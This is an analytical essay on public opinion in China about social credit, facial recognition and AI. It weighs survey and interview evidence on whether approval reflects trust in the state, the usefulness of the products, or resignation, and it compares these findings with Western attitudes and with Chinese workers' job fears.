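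Approval was highest among older people and among wealthier, better-educated city dwellers. Satisfaction with the product could also explain this pattern, because wealthier people in big cities could use more of the rewards. Stanford SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, a summary of research by Chuncheng Liu, reports the same pattern for wealth, education and urban status, but less support among Party members and others close to the Party-state. If approval came mainly from trust in the state, Party members should have been among the strongest supporters. Liu suggests that some of them resent the extra scrutiny and lack the power to avoid it.

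Some of the approval was about protection. According to MERICS, the better-off respondents saw social credit as a way to deal with unsafe food, polluters and online scams, and 72% of all respondents said that a company's rating influenced what they bought. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* adds that three-quarters thought Chinese society had a trust problem that social credit could help to solve. This is a wish for protection more than trust in the regulator, because a diner who was sure that inspectors had closed every dirty restaurant would not need to look up a restaurant's score.

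The 15 interviews that accompanied the survey produced similar results, and an article in Good Authority, a political science publication, takes this as a sign that respondents had not hidden their views. That is weak evidence, since someone who conceals doubts in an online questionnaire is unlikely to reveal them to a researcher in person. Still, some interviewees worried that the powerful might escape the rules, and one pointed out how hard it would be to raise a low score after a long illness. Approval also depended on what people knew. In a later experiment, students supported social credit less after reading about its use in repression.

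### Facial recognition in four countries

A survey on facial recognition separated the technology from its provider more clearly. In August and September 2019, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, recruited people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States through more than 100 apps and analysed the answers of the 6,099 who had heard of facial recognition. The table shows the percentage who accepted it in general, for private and government use, and under the management of the central government, private companies or a public-private partnership.

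| Country | In general | Private use | Government use | Run by central government | Run by private companies | Run by a partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67 | 71 | 51 | 60 | 17 | 53 |
| Britain | 50 | 50 | 42 | 47 | 20 | 51 |
| United States | 48 | 52 | 37 | 35 | 30 | 48 |
| Germany | 38 | 33 | 38 | 37 | 15 | 58 |

Chinese respondents were 20 points more likely to accept facial recognition for private use than for government use. That looks like satisfaction with a convenient product, which more than 78% of them had come across on smartphones. But they were also 43 points more likely to accept the central government than private companies as the provider, compared with a difference of only five points among Americans. The Chinese respondents both liked the product and wanted the state to run it. Kostka and colleagues point out that almost every state system involves a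 private company, so respondents may not have thought much about who supplies the technology.

The gap between China and the United States therefore depends on the question. China led by 19 points on private use, 14 on government use and 25 on the central government as provider, but trailed by 13 on private companies as providers. A general question about accepting the technology would not show these differences.

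In the same study, people in China who expected facial recognition to bring convenience and efficiency were more accepting of it. Those who thought it more reliable than other ways of proving identity had about 2.2 times the odds of a higher level of acceptance. For example, if half of the people who doubt its reliability accept it, about 69% of those who think it reliable would. People who expected violations of privacy, discrimination or more surveillance were less accepting.

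These results support the view that usefulness matters, but they cannot show that it matters more than trust in the state, because the analysis included no measure of political trust. The sample may also over-represent people who like technology, since all the respondents were using apps when they received the invitation.

Both surveys predate the pandemic's health codes, the platform campaign and the 2021 law on personal information. Unease about companies was growing before that law. The Star's *Survey* (2021) reports that 87% of the 1,515 people a Beijing News think tank questioned in January 2021 opposed facial recognition in commercial areas, and that respondents supported more regulation.

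Given this, the 73% in the 2026 Ipsos poll who trust firms using AI with their data seems surprisingly high. The new law may have reassured people. But people can reject a camera in a shop without distrusting every company, and the tendency to agree with survey statements could have raised the later figure. Because the same question wasn't asked at both dates, we can't tell how much opinion changed.

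*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), a more recent and narrower comparison, asked about 600 people in China, Europe and the United States about traffic cameras. Chinese participants accepted AI-enhanced cameras more than Americans did, by 1.30 standard deviations, and more than Europeans did, by 1.04. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average Chinese participant was more accepting than about 90% of the Americans. For AI cameras combined with public shaming, the gaps were wider, at 1.58 with Americans and 1.76 with Europeans. The high acceptance found in 2019 was evidently not limited to that year. But traffic cameras are a state use of AI with an obvious safety benefit, so this result doesn't show whether trust or usefulness explains the acceptance either.

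Trust in the regulator and satisfaction with the technology may be hard to separate even in principle. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, concludes that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems. A patient who trusts her hospital may trust its diagnostic software for that reason alone, then think better of the hospital when the software works.

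### What 58 people said about surveillance

Interviews can show how people connect these attitudes. *Privacy in China* (Ollier-Malaterre, 2023) draws on interviews in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu in 2019. The Conversation's *Digital surveillance is omnipresent in China. Here’s how citizens are coping* describes more fully what the 58 interviewees said.

Many interviewees described the government as a benevolent parent who keeps its children safe and prosperous. They also expected technology to solve almost any problem. But their support for surveillance began with a fear of other people. Almost every interviewee complained that their fellow citizens lacked "moral quality" and behaved like children. They saw cameras and digital records as a good way to catch wrongdoers and make everyone behave better. These interviewees spoke of bad conduct in general, while respondents in the social credit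 survey were thinking more of scams and dishonest businesses.

Their idea of privacy was also about other people. They wanted to hide their income, health and marriage problems from relatives, colleagues and bosses, partly to avoid losing face. Some used WeChat's detailed privacy settings very skilfully while seeming unaware of the other traces they left online. According to Ollier-Malaterre, a few wanted protection from companies, but none seemed to think about protection from the government.

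This affects how to read a poll. Someone who thinks of privacy as keeping her salary secret from her cousins may say that her data is safe without considering what a company or a ministry does with it. A person who wants the state to watch dishonest neighbours may have no opinion on how well it regulates chatbots.

The state has encouraged this way of thinking. *Protecting society from itself* (University of Vienna, 2026) describes research by Christoph Steinhardt and Christian Göbel on how Chinese social media users discuss social credit. They found that the state had some success in presenting deeper intrusion as protection against a society without norms. People may fear others' conduct because they have been cheated, but the state also tells them what the remedy is.

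The same interviewees who called surveillance indispensable also expressed frustration, fear and anger about it. Nearly 90% used some mental tactic to distance themselves from it. Some told themselves nobody was really watching. Others thought surveillance was meant for criminals or important people, and one said, "I'm not a big potato." Others concentrated on daily life, where they could not manage without payment and taxi apps. Some had given up, including one who said, "I don't know how to avoid this risk, I just accept it."

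A questionnaire would probably count many of these people as supporters. Their support was real, and they could explain what they hoped surveillance would achieve, but it came with a burden that a single question about approval would miss. Later research also found resignation. Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society’s acceptance of biometric surveillance* reports that Chinese respondents cared about privacy but expected businesses and the government to take their data anyway.

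The interviews cannot show how common any of these views are. In the book review *Ollier-Malaterre's Living with Digital Surveillance in China*, Siqueira Cassiano (2024) notes that most interviewees had degrees, compared with less than a fifth of the population, and that the host universities recruited them. Ollier-Malaterre tried to balance this by talking to taxi drivers, cleaners and security guards, often through interpreters. But people chosen by a university may be careful about what they tell a foreign researcher it is hosting.

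Recruiting interviewees through friends makes them more honest, but it limits a study to people whom the researchers' contacts know. For *Knowing is Disturbing*, a study of emotions under digital surveillance and censorship, Guo and Kostka arranged 50 interviews with 64 people in spring 2023 through chains of trusted contacts. The interviewees' average age was 29, and 94% had been to university. Many spoke openly, but in four interviews without a recording, people were guarded from the start and gave evasive answers.

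### Resignation in Western interviews

Resignation about privacy also exists in the West. Ollier-Malaterre compares the attitudes of some interviewees to the apathy that researchers have found there. In focus groups with young American adults, Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick found that participants understood the risks of sharing information online and took some precautions, but felt they could no longer control information once they had shared it. They blamed companies' obscure practices and the way friends could expose them.

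Western resignation extends to state surveillance. After the Snowden disclosures, Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable held focus groups in Britain and interviewed political activists. They found that people were uneasy about how little they knew or controlled, but resigned to it. They argued that this resignation did not amount to consent.

Resignation alone therefore cannot explain why Chinese respondents are more positive. Americans and Britons who feel powerless over their data tell pollsters they are worried, while many Chinese respondents in a similar position say they approve. The interviews suggest that one reason is that people in China had a hopeful story to set against their unease, in which a protective government uses technology to civilise a disorderly society. Westerners who feel resigned seem to have no equivalent story. They may also find it easier to criticise the state, so some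 of the contrast could reflect what people are willing to say rather than what they feel.

### How people in China discuss AI and work

People in China discuss fear about jobs more openly than fear of the state. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, a newsletter article from June 2026, cites a survey of more than 3,000 internet users by the technology company Tencent's research institute. Nearly 80% worried that AI would make their professional skills less valuable, and younger people were more anxious about work. The People's Daily reported in 2025 that about 72% of young respondents were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology", but that wording combines worry about AI with worry about a poor job market.

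Much of this anxiety turns into competition. Selena Guo, who researches technology and society at an advisory firm, told ChinaTalk that people fear losing jobs to someone who has learned the latest AI tool. Bosses also press employees to use AI. One developer's joke program went viral because it captured the mood. It would supposedly "distill" colleagues so that they could keep producing after AI had replaced them.

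Workers have few ways to resist together. The official union federation has about 300 million members but must support the Party's policy of adopting AI. Chinese labour law does require employers to justify a dismissal, which most American employers do not have to do. A financial technology company in Hangzhou told an employee that AI could do his quality checks, offered him a job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and fired him when he refused. He won more than 260,000 yuan in compensation.

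The authorities publicised the Hangzhou decision, along with an earlier one from Beijing, as a model for other cases. Both decisions rejected the argument that AI's lower cost is enough to justify a dismissal. State media, which had once compared opponents of driverless taxis to people who smashed machines, had also begun to treat fear of automation as a real problem for the government. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ChinaTalk that officials handling a case are supposed to look for its educational value. Whether a case becomes nationally important often depends on whether Beijing wants to send the message it carries.

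Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that the lack of public resistance to AI in China reflects "control, not consent". She notes that people can discuss job losses and scams, especially when they treat them as matters of responsible government. But censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised a planned national internet identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. China also has no independent digital rights groups or unions to turn private complaints into a campaign.

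This is a good reason not to treat the absence of protest as evidence of trust, but it does not show how much opposition is hidden. Some of the quiet may be indifference. A student who did fieldwork in Guizhou, a province with many data centres, told ChinaTalk that residents were neither hostile to the centres nor proud of them, and saw little effect on people like themselves. Weak property rights would also make it hard for residents to stop a data centre if they objected.

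Both articles rely on experts, selected conversations and well-known cases, so they are better at explaining what people can say and do than at measuring what they think. Wang Hanyang, a Chinese technology writer interviewed by ChinaTalk, warns that the Chinese founders and investors who meet Americans lead lives that have nothing in common with those of average people. Others whom an English-language newsletter can easily reach may also be unrepresentative.

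### Expecting replacement and welcoming AI

In the 2026 Ipsos data, Chinese respondents are the most positive of any in the 32 countries about what AI will do for them, even though they are also the most likely to use AI tools they do not always trust, and Chinese workers are about twice as likely as American ones to expect AI to replace their job. Any explanation of Chinese attitudes has to account for all three findings. The table gives percentages. Ipsos asked only people in work about job replacement and saving time.

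| Country | AI is likely to replace my job within five years | AI will make my job better | AI will make the job market better | AI saved me time at work last year | I use AI tools I don't always trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 52 | 71 | 55 | 90 | 79 |
| India | 58 | 63 | 54 | 83 | 67 |
| Indonesia | 56 | 60 | 37 | 85 | 76 |
| South Korea | 40 | 24 | 14 | 60 | 69 |
| United States | 25 | 30 | 18 | 49 | 49 |
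| Britain | 22 | 22 | 14 | 45 | 50 |
| Germany | 16 | 30 | 14 | 38 | 54 |

If Chinese workers answered the question about improving their job the same way as the whole sample, at least 23% of them expect AI both to replace their job and to make it better (52 + 71 − 100). These workers may expect to move to a better post, or may have taken "my job" to mean their working life. Workers in India, Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia are even more likely to expect AI to replace their job, and people there are also keen on AI, so the combination is not unique to China.

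**Job prospects** could explain why more people are not afraid of being replaced by AI. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Chinese workers who expected AI to replace them rose from 43% to 52%, but the share of respondents who thought it would improve the job market also rose, from 44% to 55%. People who have seen decades of growth may assume that new jobs will replace old ones, which would fit the market-focused view. But growth has slowed, and ChinaTalk describes young people who no longer expect to live better than their parents. The respondents who expect a better job market may also be partly different people from those who expect to be replaced.

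The type of work also matters. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers do jobs that require physical presence, compared with 47% in the United States. Today's AI threatens such jobs less than desk jobs. Ipsos's urban, educated Chinese panel probably overrepresents office workers, so it may exaggerate the fear of replacement as well as the enthusiasm.

Habit is a better explanation for using AI without trusting it. Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes to write a report by hand. With a chatbot, she can draft and check one in 20 minutes, but one draft in five is so poor that she has to start again by hand. She then averages 32 minutes per report (20 + 0.2 × 60). The tool saves her almost half her time even though she is right not to trust it. Since 90% of Chinese workers say that AI saved them time, many could be in her position, and they wouldn't need confidence in a regulator to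 keep using it.

**Lack of alternatives** probably also increases AI use. An employee whose boss insists on AI, or whose rivals for promotion all use it, cannot easily refuse. This fits the fatalism in Ollier-Malaterre's interviews. But pressure explains why people use AI better than it explains why they are enthusiastic about it. People who felt forced to use AI could still say that it had more drawbacks than benefits, yet only 10% of Chinese respondents disagreed that it had more benefits than drawbacks.

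**Confidence in state remedies** has the least direct evidence behind it. The Hangzhou ruling came in April 2026, and Ipsos finished its interviews on 3 April, so the ruling can have had little or no effect on the answers. The safety net for workers who lose their jobs is also uneven, since many welfare provisions exclude gig workers and rural residents, and Xi has criticised generous welfare for encouraging laziness. People could still believe that Beijing would step in if unemployment became serious, but Ipsos did not ask about this.

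Responses to one question in the poll might reflect confidence that someone is policing the market. Ipsos asked how people would react if they knew that advertisers had influenced a chatbot's answers. In China, 34% would trust the information less and 32% would trust it more, compared with 55% and 14% in the United States. Wei Zexi's death gave Chinese users particular reason to be wary of paid results, but they may think that advertising rules now protect them, or they may just find advertisements useful.

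Comparisons between countries give some support to the explanation based on trust in the regulator. Across 16 Western and Asian countries, the share of people who trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly in 2025 correlates at about 0.75 with the share who were excited by AI products in 2026. But differences in economic growth, age or the habit of agreeing with survey statements could also produce this correlation. Enthusiasm does not require a trusted regulator either, since AI products excite a larger share of people in South Korea than in Singapore, although a far smaller share trust the government to regulate AI.
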